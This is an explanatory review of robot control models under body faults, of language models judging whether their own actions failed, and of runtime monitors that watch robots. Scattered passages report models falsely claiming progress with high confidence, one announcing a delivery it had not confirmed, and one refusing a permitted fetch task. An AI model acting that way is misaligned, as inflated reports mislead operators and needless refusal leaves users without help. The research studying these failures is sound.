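Training on varied examples is a common way to make a model robust. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on scenes with varied camera views, lighting and other visible features. Averaged over the five severity levels, it succeeded 78.7% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. With rotated commands, it succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT.

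This is expected if the arm in the training examples always moved as commanded. A model can learn from such examples that the same cup looks different from another angle, but they include no commands that produce the wrong motion. To detect such a fault, a model would have to compare its last command with the motion that followed, and a model that receives only the current image has no record of the command.

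Cui and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT further on its original training demonstrations, replayed under randomly chosen camera set-ups. Its scores on latent faults did not change. In one version, its success rate on the longest tasks fell to 69% even on the unaltered robot.

### Locked, limited and stiff joints

LIBERO-RIG leaves the arm's joints working normally. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also uses LIBERO, but impairs one joint at a time by locking it, restricting it to a small part of its range or multiplying its friction. Each model made 2,000 attempts for every combination of joint and fault.

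Locking one joint reduced π0.5's success rate from 96.6% to 48.4%, averaged over the arm's seven joints, but the effect varied widely by joint. Locking the second joint from the base, which mainly raises and lowers the arm, reduced the rate to zero, and locking the fourth reduced it to 5.1%. With the fifth or sixth joint locked, π0.5 still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Some of these failures were unavoidable, because an arm with a locked joint cannot reach every position. Jo and colleagues argue that this does not explain all of them, since a stiff joint can still reach the same positions, yet 300 times the normal friction reduced π0.5's average success rate to 55.1%. Their argument is about geometry and does not establish that the motor was strong enough to reach those positions. With that friction in the fourth joint, success was 5.9%, almost the same as when the joint was locked.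 The second joint supports their argument better, because success was 34.0% with high friction and zero with a lock, so the stiff joint was evidently still moving.

Two existing remedies did not help. The first, constrained inverse kinematics, holds the faulty joint fixed and calculates angles for the other joints that bring the hand as close as possible to its target. Jo and colleagues gave the method the faulty joint's identity, which a real robot would have to work out. Even so, π0.5 averaged 46.8% with a locked joint, slightly worse than with no fix. They attribute this to the method working one step at a time. Small errors remain after each step and the other joints take up unusual positions, so the arm gradually moves away from anything in the model's training. The second remedy, RobustVLA, trains the model on several kinds of disturbance, including noisy commands. It scored 47.5%.

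Another experiment tested whether a model can recover after a fault ends. The simulated arm ran with a locked joint for a set number of steps, then the joint was released and the model tried to finish the task. The longer the fault lasted, the less often the model succeeded. A late alarm may therefore leave the model unable to finish even if a technician repairs the joint immediately.

Jo and colleagues' own correction, J-PARC, works while the fault is present and leaves the VLA model unchanged. One small network uses recent joint movements to infer which joint is faulty. A second uses that result, plus recent commands and body states, to adjust the direction and distance of the hand's next movements. To train the second network, they paired runs from the same starting position, one with a healthy arm and one with a locked joint. Where the hand of the arm with the locked joint strayed more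 than 2 cm from the healthy arm's path, the training target redirected it towards that path.

The table gives average success over the seven joints.

| Fault in one joint | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with J-PARC | π0.5 | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Limited to 5% of its range | 56.4% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Limited to 3% of its range | 52.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 61.2% |
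| Locked | 42.3% | 46.8% | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| 150 times the friction | 52.4% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| 200 times the friction | 48.8% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| 300 times the friction | 46.4% | 50.4% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

J-PARC's gains are modest but consistent, and they extend to friction, which was absent from its training. They also show that the damaged arm could have completed some of the attempts that failed without J-PARC. Knowing which joint is faulty seems to account for little of the improvement. On the five joints used in training, J-PARC raised π0.5's success rate with a locked joint from 66.7% to 71.1% without the fault inference or the recent history. Adding the inference brought it to 72.3%, and adding the history to 76.2%.

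In a small test on a real arm, π0.5 alone failed every attempt to move a bowl when either of two joints was locked, and with J-PARC it succeeded in most attempts. But J-PARC infers faults from the joint encoders' readings. If an encoder had a constant offset, the measured movements could look normal and J-PARC would have little to correct.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

In a LIBERO-RIG task that involves putting a mug in a microwave, the robot could still grasp the mug with the largest gripper pads, but the mug slipped out on the way. To complete the task, the model would have had to detect that the mug was gone and move the gripper back to pick it up.

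Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, tested π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They made the gripper close too early, beside the cup. The body state then showed a closed gripper, as it would after a grasp, while the cameras showed that the cup was not in it. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm went on to the goal with an empty gripper. In the other four, it returned to the cup.

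When the test was repeated with the body-state input set to zero, the arm continued to the goal in 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in 33. The body-state input was therefore a major cause of the error, though the 17 remaining failures must have another cause. One possibility is that the training demonstrations contained few missed grasps, so the model had little experience of going back.

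Removing the body-state input lowered the success rate in ordinary use from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs its body state. That may overstate the need, because a model trained on real joint readings may perform badly when it receives zeros. A model trained without body state would be a fairer comparison.

Their alternative, also called ReViP, keeps the body state and strengthens the visual evidence. A separate vision-language model examines the images once per action chunk and describes the stage of the task, for example that the arm is not holding the cheese. ReViP converts this description into numbers that amplify or weaken features of the image and instruction inside π0:

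new feature = old feature + α × (γ × old feature + β)

The description determines γ and β, and training sets α, the overall strength of the adjustment.

Li and colleagues tested ReViP on eight simulated tasks in which an object drops, an object trades places with a similar one, or an object and its goal both start in new positions. On average, π0 succeeded in 36% of trials and ReViP in 59%, or 62% when a larger model provided the descriptions. On the real arm, π0 recovered from a dropped cup in 4 of 10 trials and ReViP in 8 of 10.

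These success rates are less direct evidence about false completion than the 50-trial gripper test, because a model that detects a dropped bottle, goes back and fails the second grasp gets the same score as one that never detects the drop.

### Whether a model needs its body state

Zhao and colleagues made the fairer comparison by training versions of π0.5 with and without body state. On 45 short simulated kitchen tasks, success was 54.6% without body state and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on how the state entered the model. Only the highest figure, from writing the state as text in the instruction, was a statistically clear improvement. These differences are far smaller than the 30 points that π0 lost in Li and colleagues' test, although the tasks and robots also differ.

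The best place to feed the body state into the model depended on the task and on how much history the state included. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 20 longer tasks, where the model without body state succeeded 28.4% of the time. Feeding the current state into the vision-language part of the model raised success to 34.4%, while feeding it directly into the part that generates motion gave 28.2%. With the last eight states instead of one, success was 39.0% using the motion part and 33.8% using the vision-language part.

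Eight states also give the model more input, which alone could have helped. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a version that received eight copies of the current state, and it reached only 30.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing how the state had changed. Longer histories of up to 96 states could worsen performance, especially in tasks with knobs and switches. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per design, so small differences between designs may be chance.

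Zhao and colleagues showed that history improves normal control, but they did not inject faults, so their results don't show whether it helps a model notice damage such as a stuck joint.

Other evidence suggests that high success on standard tasks does not require body state. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that receives images, an instruction and a short text description of the robot, but no joint readings. The model succeeded in 97.9% of attempts on the LIBERO benchmark. The description gives the type of robot, its number of arms and its control rate. This description would not change if a joint locked, so the model would have to infer the damage from the images.

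A model can also learn to use body state as a shortcut during training. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of a household-robot competition, describes a model that predicted recorded movements well but mostly jittered in place when it controlled a simulated robot. According to the student, the model had learned to continue whatever motion the joints were already making, so it never learned to start one. The team hid the joint positions in up to 60% of training examples to force the model to use the images. The evidence is informal and lacks a controlled comparison, but this is a plausible example of how a model comes to depend too heavily on joint positions.

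### Why models ignore one reading and rely on another

Cui and colleagues found that most models work almost normally with a badly corrupted hand pose, but Li and colleagues found that a closed gripper can outweigh what the cameras show. Architecture cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested π0, though in separately trained versions. π0 lost only four percentage points in LIBERO-RIG with the harshest noise in its reported pose.

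The more important difference is which reading was misleading. Cui and colleagues altered the hand's reported position and orientation but not the gripper reading. The cameras already show where the hand is, so a model can do without the reported position. The gripper reading helps indicate the stage of the task. In demonstrations, a gripper that has just closed beside a cup is usually about to carry it, and a model trained to imitate those demonstrations is likely to learn this pattern.

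The errors also differed in type. Random noise produces a pose that jumps about and disagrees with the images. In Li and colleagues' test, the reading correctly showed that the gripper had closed. The model's behaviour reflected a wrong interpretation of that reading, which a better encoder would not have prevented.

The tasks also required different responses. A model in LIBERO-RIG could ignore the reported pose and continue its learned sequence, but a model with an empty gripper had to abandon that sequence and return to an earlier step.

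Architecture matters in some cases. False body-state readings cannot affect the three models in LIBERO-RIG that do not take body state as input. X-VLA needs the pose to set its targets, so it is vulnerable to noise that the other models tolerate. A model's tolerance for one corrupted reading is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate another. A direct test would corrupt only the gripper reading, in the models and tasks that Cui and colleagues used for the hand pose.

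### Late commands and old images

Delay was the most destructive fault that Cui and colleagues measured. In a pilot study, they made the arm carry out each command 50 to 400 milliseconds late. At 400 milliseconds, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%.

The final benchmark leaves out delay because software around the model can remove its effect by having the robot wait until the arm has settled, take a new image and plan again. This works in LIBERO because the objects do not move by themselves. It may not work around people, since someone reaching across a table may keep moving while the robot waits.

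A separate experiment changed how often the robot received commands. At five commands a second instead of 20, each had longer to take effect, so the arm moved farther than it had in training. In one replayed chunk of commands, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. OpenVLA-OFT also went 1.6 seconds between images instead of 0.4. Its success rate fell to about 10% of normal.

Cui and colleagues then tried to separate the causes, and found that both models gained more from fresh images than from extra time. Giving OpenVLA-OFT four times as long to finish brought it back to only 21% of its normal rate, but restoring a new image every 0.4 seconds brought it to 80%. For π0.5, which already received new images more often, extra time raised the rate from 50% to 80% of normal, and more frequent images raised it to 89%.

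However, planning more often does not always help. The student reports that the simulated robot did about three times better when it carried out 50 motions before planning again than when it planned at every step and averaged the results. The student thinks this is because the model had no memory, so it kept abandoning plans it had begun. But the longer plans left the robot without new images for about two seconds, long enough for a hand moving at 0.5 m/s to travel a metre.

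None of these experiments slows the model's computation while the arm keeps moving. Delaying the commands is the closest substitute, because in both cases the arm makes a motion suited to a position the hand has already left. Li and colleagues measured 45 milliseconds per decision for π0 and 175 milliseconds for OpenVLA-OFT on a powerful data-centre processor. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 9 cm in 175 milliseconds.

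*Qwen-VLA* reports results on DOMINO, a set of simulated tasks with moving objects. Even after training on such tasks, π0.5 succeeded 9.6% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 9.1%. Qwen-VLA did best, at 26.6%, without that training. Acting on old images is only one possible reason for these low scores, because a model must also predict where an object will go.

### What success rates leave out

A success rate counts an arm that stops 2 cm short of a cup the same as one that drives its hand into the table. Neither LIBERO-RIG nor the joint-fault experiments measure how hard the arm pressed on anything, and no person is present in the simulation. The 2 cm of noise that halved OpenVLA-OFT's success might have caused gentle misses or violent shaking, which would be far more dangerous to someone nearby.

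A higher success rate can conflict with safety. J-PARC raises the success rate by keeping a damaged arm working, but stopping may be better when a person is nearby. A robot that stopped whenever a joint locked would score zero in Jo and colleagues' experiment.

The experiments also introduce one fault at a time. In a real arm, a worn joint might have both high friction and an inaccurate encoder. A correction such as J-PARC would then have to diagnose the friction from the faulty encoder's readings.

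Evidence from real robots is limited to a few arms and simple tasks. Li and colleagues' gripper test had 50 trials per condition, and most of their other real-robot results come from sets of ten trials. Jo and colleagues locked only two joints on their real arm, partly because repeated tests with the other joints locked could have damaged the arm.

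## Experiments on whether language models notice that their actions failed

When π0 carried an empty gripper to the goal, researchers could only infer from its motion that it had not detected the failed grasp. A language-model planner can answer questions in words, so researchers can ask it after every action what has changed and how sure it is, then compare its answers with the simulator's records.

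### Seventeen silent disturbances

Yang and colleagues gave eight current models the same 100 household tasks, for 800 runs. The tasks ranged from simple bodily actions to sequences such as washing the face and then eating bread. Before each action, the model reported which of the task's requirements it had met so far, and whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a loss. It also forecast which requirements it would have met by the end. The model stated its confidence in every report. A list of requirements counted as right only if it matched the simulator's list exactly.

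The simulator could interfere with an action in 17 ways. In seven of them, the action had no effect, so a door stayed shut or the body stayed seated. Three cut a movement short, for instance by carrying out only half of a requested turn. The rest included dropping a held object, moving the body out of range and switching the lights back on. The simulator sent no error message, so the model had to work out what had happened from its next image and the text description of its body.

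That text was always accurate, so the experiment tests whether a model uses correct information about its body and cannot show whether it would detect a false reading. The test is also easier than working on a real robot, where software can only infer what the hand is holding.

### Progress that did not happen

In the later part of a run, all eight models overestimated how much of the task they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They did better early on, when "nothing done yet" is usually the right answer. Later, a model has to check that its latest action worked and that its earlier results still hold.

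All eight models' accuracy fell more than their stated confidence over the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash stated about 96 to 97% confidence throughout, while the other seven became less confident.

A wrong report about one step can also distort the forecast for the whole task. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by an average of 30.6 points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. But in 87.5% of cases the model repeated its previous forecast, and about nine in ten of those repeated forecasts predicted complete success.

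These averages don't isolate the effect of a fault, because 49.1% of the runs had no disturbance. The others averaged about 1.8 disturbances each. Some errors had nothing to do with the body. In one run, a model that was supposed to eat bread picked up and ate an eggplant, then reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress because the bread was gone.

Using a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem either. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded at more tasks and was more accurate about its progress than GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI places in a higher tier. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both measures. Each model was tested on 100 tasks, though, so a small gap could be due to chance.

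### The dropped mop

The models recognised real progress fairly well. They mostly erred by reporting progress when nothing had changed or by overlooking the loss of something they had already achieved.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the second error in a task to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down. It picked up the mop and correctly reported progress, with 99% confidence. On its next action, the simulator made it drop the mop. DeepSeek reported that nothing had changed, again with 99% confidence, reasoning that the mopping had failed and that it was not yet seated.

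Both reasons were true. The model noticed that its action had failed but not that its hand was now empty, even though its input included what it was holding. Around people, this mistake could matter more than the dirty floor, because somebody may trip over the mop.

A few lines of ordinary code could have caught the loss by comparing what the hand held before and after the action. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which software keeps checking every condition the robot has already met instead of relying on the model's account of the latest step. On a real robot, such a check is only as reliable as the estimate of what the hand holds.

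False reports of progress had several causes, whose shares differed between models. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71.3% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports and 66.7% of DeepSeek's. More than half of Terra's came from acting on the right object without meeting the task's conditions, such as sitting down before closing the door. These shares are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, which sorted the reports into categories, was also one of the models tested.

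### What the stated confidence is worth

An overconfident model could still be useful if its confidence dropped whenever it was wrong. Yang and colleagues tested for this with the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right reports from wrong ones. The table also gives the calibration error, in percentage points, before and after a correction.

| Model | AUROC, requirements met so far | AUROC, effect of last action | Calibration error, effect of last action | Same error after correction |
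|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.93 | 0.83 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.89 | 0.75 | 27.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.89 | 0.76 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 30.3 | 6.5 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.53 | 20.4 | 0.03 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, the level of guessing, so confidence is somewhat informative about whether a report is right. It is less informative for reports about the effect of the last action, which is what a robot most needs to know after a failed grasp.

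The table's AUROC figures also pool reports from different tasks, so a model can score well just by being more confident on easy tasks. But a robot needs to know which step of its current task to recheck. Within single runs, four of the eight models scored below 0.60 on the effect of the last action, and Gemini scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

The correction replaces each stated confidence with a value closer to the accuracy seen in other tasks. It reduced every model's calibration error. Gemini's error fell almost to zero, but only because all its corrected scores were within the same ten-point range, close to its average accuracy. Because the scores barely change from one action to the next, an operator can learn from them how often the model is right overall, but not whether it is right about a particular action.

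Yang and colleagues suggest using corrected confidence to trigger a second check or a call for help. That would catch some errors, but it would not have caught the dropped mop, because DeepSeek's confidence was exactly the same for its wrong report as for the correct one before it.

### Why the grasp failed

A robot that knows its grasp failed still has to work out why, because a weak grip and a heavy object need different remedies. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether models can do this. They used a simulated arm and caused each failure themselves, so they always knew the right answer. In some runs they made the object slip by weakening the grip, making the object heavier or reducing friction. In others they kept the robot from finding the object, for example by hiding it or dimming the lights.

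They first measured how much each sensor reveals, by training small programs called classifiers to name the cause from that sensor's data alone.

| Failure | Data | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy from always naming the commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object slips from the grip | Wrist forces and gripper readings | 98.6% | 34.7% |
| Object slips from the grip | Camera images | 54.5% | 34.7% |
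| Robot cannot find the object | Camera images | 91.0% | 31.5% |

The gap between force data and images is partly an artifact of the simulator, which doesn't render grip strength, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. The force result is still encouraging for robots with a wrist sensor, and it held when the classifier was trained only on mild faults and tested on severe ones.

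Pathak and Krishna were right to be careful about high scores. Another of their classifiers named the cause of failed placements with 99.8% accuracy, but this dropped to 60.5% when they moved the camera to new angles. One of the injected causes moved the container, and the classifier had learned where the container usually appears in the picture.

They then showed images of each failed attempt to six open vision-language models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and asked for the cause. On grasp failures, always naming the most common cause would have been right in 40.0% of the test cases, and the best model was right in 34.3%. On detection failures, two models, Pixtral (41.7%) and Cosmos3-Nano (38.9%), beat the equivalent baseline of 30.6% when they had to answer. There were only 36 detection cases, so Pixtral got four more right than the baseline and Cosmos3-Nano got three more.

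Next, the models received the force data as ten lines of text giving the peak and average forces, how the gripper's opening changed and when slipping began. Four of the six now beat the 40.0% baseline on grasp failures without any images: Llama 3.2 (54.3%), InternVL3 (51.4%), Pixtral (48.6%) and Cosmos3-Nano (45.7%). Qwen2.5-VL reached 51.4%, but only when it also received the images. Cosmos-Reason2, a model built for physical reasoning, stayed at 28.6% with or without images.

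There were only 35 test cases, and the four models beat the baseline by two to five of them. The comparison with their own earlier answers is more convincing, since Llama went from 11 right to 19. The models had seemed unable to diagnose a failed grasp partly because they lacked the sensor data that records it, which many planners also lack.

The small classifier was still far more accurate than any of the language models. In a separate check on detection failures, two models picked the right cause 90 to 100% of the time when given the relevant fact in one plain sentence. A sensible design would therefore use a small, specialised program to read the force sensor and send the result to the language model as a sentence.

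### When "cannot be determined" depends on the order of the answers

Some of the models often answered that the cause of a failure "cannot be determined", but whether Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer depended largely on its position in the list, which suggests that the choice did not reflect appropriate caution. When Pathak and Krishna put the option last, Qwen chose it for every grasp failure and 78% of detection failures. When they moved it to the top, Qwen chose it for at most 6% of grasp failures and no detection failures. With the option at the top, Qwen picked the second answer in 33 of 35 grasp cases, whatever that answer was.

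Cosmos-Reason2 behaved similarly on detection failures, where moving the option cut its refusals from 94% to 3%. But on grasp failures, both Cosmos models refused almost every time, regardless of the option's position or wording. Refusing is the right response when the images show little of the cause, as with grasp failures, but Cosmos3-Nano also usually refused on detection failures, where the images do show the cause.

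The models' stated confidence was no more informative. Qwen stated 50% on every grasp failure, while Cosmos-Reason2 always stated 100%, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These results are much worse than those from the household tasks, but the models were also much smaller and most were older. The study included no frontier models, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

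An engineer can easily detect this kind of bias by asking the same question several times with the possible answers in a different order each time. If the diagnosis changes with the order, the robot should not act on it.

### Act, sense or ask

A robot with an uncertain diagnosis can act on it, consult another of its own sensors, or ask a person. Pathak and Krishna calculate which is cheapest on average. They measure costs in units of one retry:

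- The right repair costs 1.
- A wrong repair costs 11, which is 10 for the damage and delay plus 1 for the repair that then works.
- A question costs 3, for interrupting somebody.

The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

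acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when 5 = 8.5p, so p = 0.588. Below that, the robot should ask.

If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average loss is 11 − 4 = 7.0 for acting and 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the average loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

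The threshold depends heavily on the assumed penalties. If the penalty for asking a question is 1 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it is 10 the robot should never ask. Near people, the penalty for the damage and delay from a wrong repair matters just as much. Raising it from 10 to 100 gives a threshold of 0.91, and a penalty that high is plausible when the wrong repair is to squeeze harder and a person's hand is in the way.

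Reading a sensor often carries a lower penalty than asking a person, and Pathak and Krishna set it at 0.5. Qwen diagnosed grasp failures correctly 31.4% of the time from images alone and 51.4% of the time when it also had force data. Acting on the images alone would have an expected penalty of 7.9. Reading the force data first would lower that to 6.4, including the 0.5 for the reading. Asking a person has a total expected penalty of 5.5 if the penalty for the question itself is 3, and 8.5 if it is 6. Qwen should therefore ask when people are easy to interrupt and read its own sensor when they are not.

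The models did not do this. Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every stated price, while Llama asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the stated price was low. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11 to 89% of cases depending on how the instructions were worded, but the price made no difference. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should be based on accuracy that engineers have measured in advance, not on the model's confidence. That seems right for these models, but it requires someone to stage enough failures before the robot is deployed, and to repeat the tests whenever the model, the robot's surroundings or the costs change.

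Asking helped when models did it. The four models with data on this ended up with the right cause in 70 to 81% of the cases where they asked, about as often as the simulated person was right. But that person named the cause in almost the same terms as the list of answers, while people standing next to a robot will mostly only imply it, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". With replies like that, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%.

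### A wheeled robot that took the stairs

*Butter-Bench* (2025), an older experiment by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, shows a more basic gap, in what models assumed about the body they controlled. It put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms, and existing software drove it. The models had to find a delivery, work out which bag held the butter, bring it to someone and return to the charging dock. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts, while people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. Each model attempted each of the six tasks only five times.

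A model drove the robot down a flight of stairs. After the researchers told the model that it had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but not reliably. In another case, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people, but it misjudged the movement and drove off the edge. Llama 4 Maverick instead underestimated what the robot could do. It refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, despite being told in its instructions that people would put things on its tray.

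Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every physical limit of a more complex robot in its instructions. A written description can also go out of date when the body changes. For example, "you can lift two kilograms" may stop being true when a motor overheats.

The models also tended to treat a job as finished too soon. One task required the robot to wait until the person had taken the butter. The models waited in 10% of attempts, compared with 67% for the human operators. Grok 4 announced its delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later, with no evidence that anyone had taken the butter.

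The best-known episode happened while the researchers were developing the test. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to dock, got a timeout error, checked the battery and found it at 19% and not charging. It reported all of this correctly and recommended that a person check the dock. But it kept receiving the same instruction to dock, and after about twenty more rounds it was producing pages of mock error messages, therapy notes and song lyrics.

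The model noticed the failure at once and gave reasonable advice, so this was not a failure of self-monitoring. There was no limit on repeated attempts, and nobody acted on the model's message. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

### Newer models that correct their own failures

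Results from 2025 are now a poor guide to what the best models can do. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tracked language models that control robot arms directly. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but completion rates were still modest at the end of that period.

The most detailed evidence on recovery comes from *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which studied GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of manipulation tasks. Astra issued numerical commands, such as a target position for the hand, instead of choosing from ready-made actions. Each command came with a short note of what it was meant to achieve, and a second copy of Astra then judged from camera images whether the command had achieved this. Du and colleagues compared these judgements with human labels for 400 actions and report close agreement.

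Astra had repaired 57.7% of its failed actions by the end of the attempt, for example by grasping again after the object stayed on the table. Of its successful attempts, 49.8% included at least one failed action. By contrast, π0 went back for the missed cup in only 4 of 50 trials, though the tasks and robots were different.

The share of failures that Astra noticed is probably higher than 57.7%, because a model can notice a missed grasp and then miss again. Astra still succeeded less often when actions failed, in 40.3% of attempts with one or two failed actions compared with 75.1% of attempts with none. It also recovered less often from poor alignment, such as a part that doesn't quite line up with its slot, than from failed grasps.

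Du and colleagues report that handling the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of Astra's failed actions, whereas in the household tasks it was a leading cause of false progress reports. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Du and colleagues compare each action with the model's own note. A model that decided to eat the eggplant, wrote that down and ate it would pass, even if the eggplant was the wrong object.

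Noticing failures is also not enough to make a model good at the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which six frontier models moved the robot's hand one command at a time on ten LIBERO tasks. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 44%, with Astra's the highest. Specialised VLA models succeed on more than 90% of attempts across the full set of LIBERO tasks. For now, a robot builder may have to choose between a model that moves well and one that is better at noticing when it has missed.

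### Dangers in the room and faults in the body

Safety benchmarks for robots might seem the natural place to test all this. Three large ones concentrate on other dangers.

*SafeMind* (2025) pairs 5,558 instructions with images. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring hot water near a dog. Others become dangerous because of the scene, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. The rest test whether a model puts steps in a safe order and obeys stated limits. The benchmark is designed to test reasoning, not motion control.

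Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on planning problems with a hidden danger. In one example, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby, and the safe plan is to put it in a drawer. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous in about 28%. A program checks each plan by logic, assuming that every action does what its definition specifies, so the test cannot include failed actions, such as a hand not letting go of the knife.

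*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model notices that its action failed, because some of its 1,632 tasks show a robot's attempt going wrong. The model sees up to eight generated images in order and chooses a response, such as recovering by itself or handing over to a person. In one task, a glass beaker ends up leaning against the edge of its holder, and the robot should lift it clear and try again. In another, the door of an autoclave (a steriliser) stays locked after three attempts, and the robot should call a technician.

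The models had difficulty deciding when to recover by themselves and when to hand over to a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 5.7%, but it handed over 22.2% of the cases it could have resolved. Training a small model on 40,000 examples stopped it from attempting recovery when it needed help, but also raised its share of unnecessary handovers from 7.1% to 55.6%.

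In the autoclave task, the autoclave is faulty and the robot works normally. The EmbodiSafety test gives models images and text but no joint angles, forces or other readings from the robot's body, so it cannot show whether they would notice a wrong reading.

None of these three benchmarks injects a fault into the robot's body. The household tasks of Yang and colleagues include half-finished movements and dropped objects, but they measure self-assessment rather than danger to people, and the model always receives accurate information about its body. A test that combined self-assessment with danger to people would tell a planner that the robot's hand is empty while it still holds a knife, put a child in the room, and record what the planner does next.

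## Tests of monitors that watch the robot while it runs

A planner's confidence in its own work is a weak basis for deciding when to stop a robot, so researchers also build runtime monitors, separate programs that watch the robot while it works and raise an alarm or stop it. A monitor's inputs limit which faults it can detect. Some monitors read the internal activity of a VLA model, others read only the commands it sends, and a few compare those commands with readings from the motors and joints.

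### Reading the model's internal activity

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor, also called SAFE, that several later studies use as a baseline. Researchers run a VLA model on a range of tasks, save the numbers in its last layer just before they become a motion, and label each run a success or a failure. They then train a small neural network to turn those numbers into a warning score. In one version, the network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up, so the score climbs quickly while the model's activity resembles that of past failures. Researchers don't have to mark when a failed run went wrong. The scoring takes less than a millisecond.

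This version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not been trained on. The real-robot test used a Franka arm running π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on 13 tasks such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. No monitor in that test, including SAFE, scored above 0.64 on new tasks, which is not much better than guessing. *SAFE* says this is probably because the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures left no common pattern in the model's activity.

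The researchers also marked by hand when each failed simulated run went wrong, and found that an alarm could come before that moment. In the two real-world failures they illustrate, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Tests like these can easily overrate a monitor, because the LIBERO simulator ends a run when the task is done but lets a failing run continue to the time limit. A monitor could therefore score well just by counting seconds. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that elapsed time alone flagged every failure on one group of tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest run, as SAFE's simulated tests do, the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.50.

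*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports much better figures for a detector attached to π0.5. On 2,772 simulated runs, 135 of them failures, its AUROC was 0.977. At the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes. A lower threshold raised these rates to 96% and 6.1%.

Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined which parts of π0.5's internal activity indicate failure. They trained probes, small programs that each extract one piece of information from a network, to recover the direction of the next motion and the state of the gripper. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest indicator of failure on LIBERO tasks. The way the model spread its attention over the camera image was also useful, while the gripper probes were weaker indicators. Each measure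 summarises a whole run, so the ranking doesn't show how early a monitor could warn of failure during a run.

A monitor that reads the model's activity depends on what information the model receives and uses. If a joint sticks, the model's activity may look normal until the cameras show the arm in the wrong place. If the model makes little use of the reported hand pose, as was the case with OpenVLA-OFT, an error in that pose may barely change the model's activity.

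### Reading only the commands

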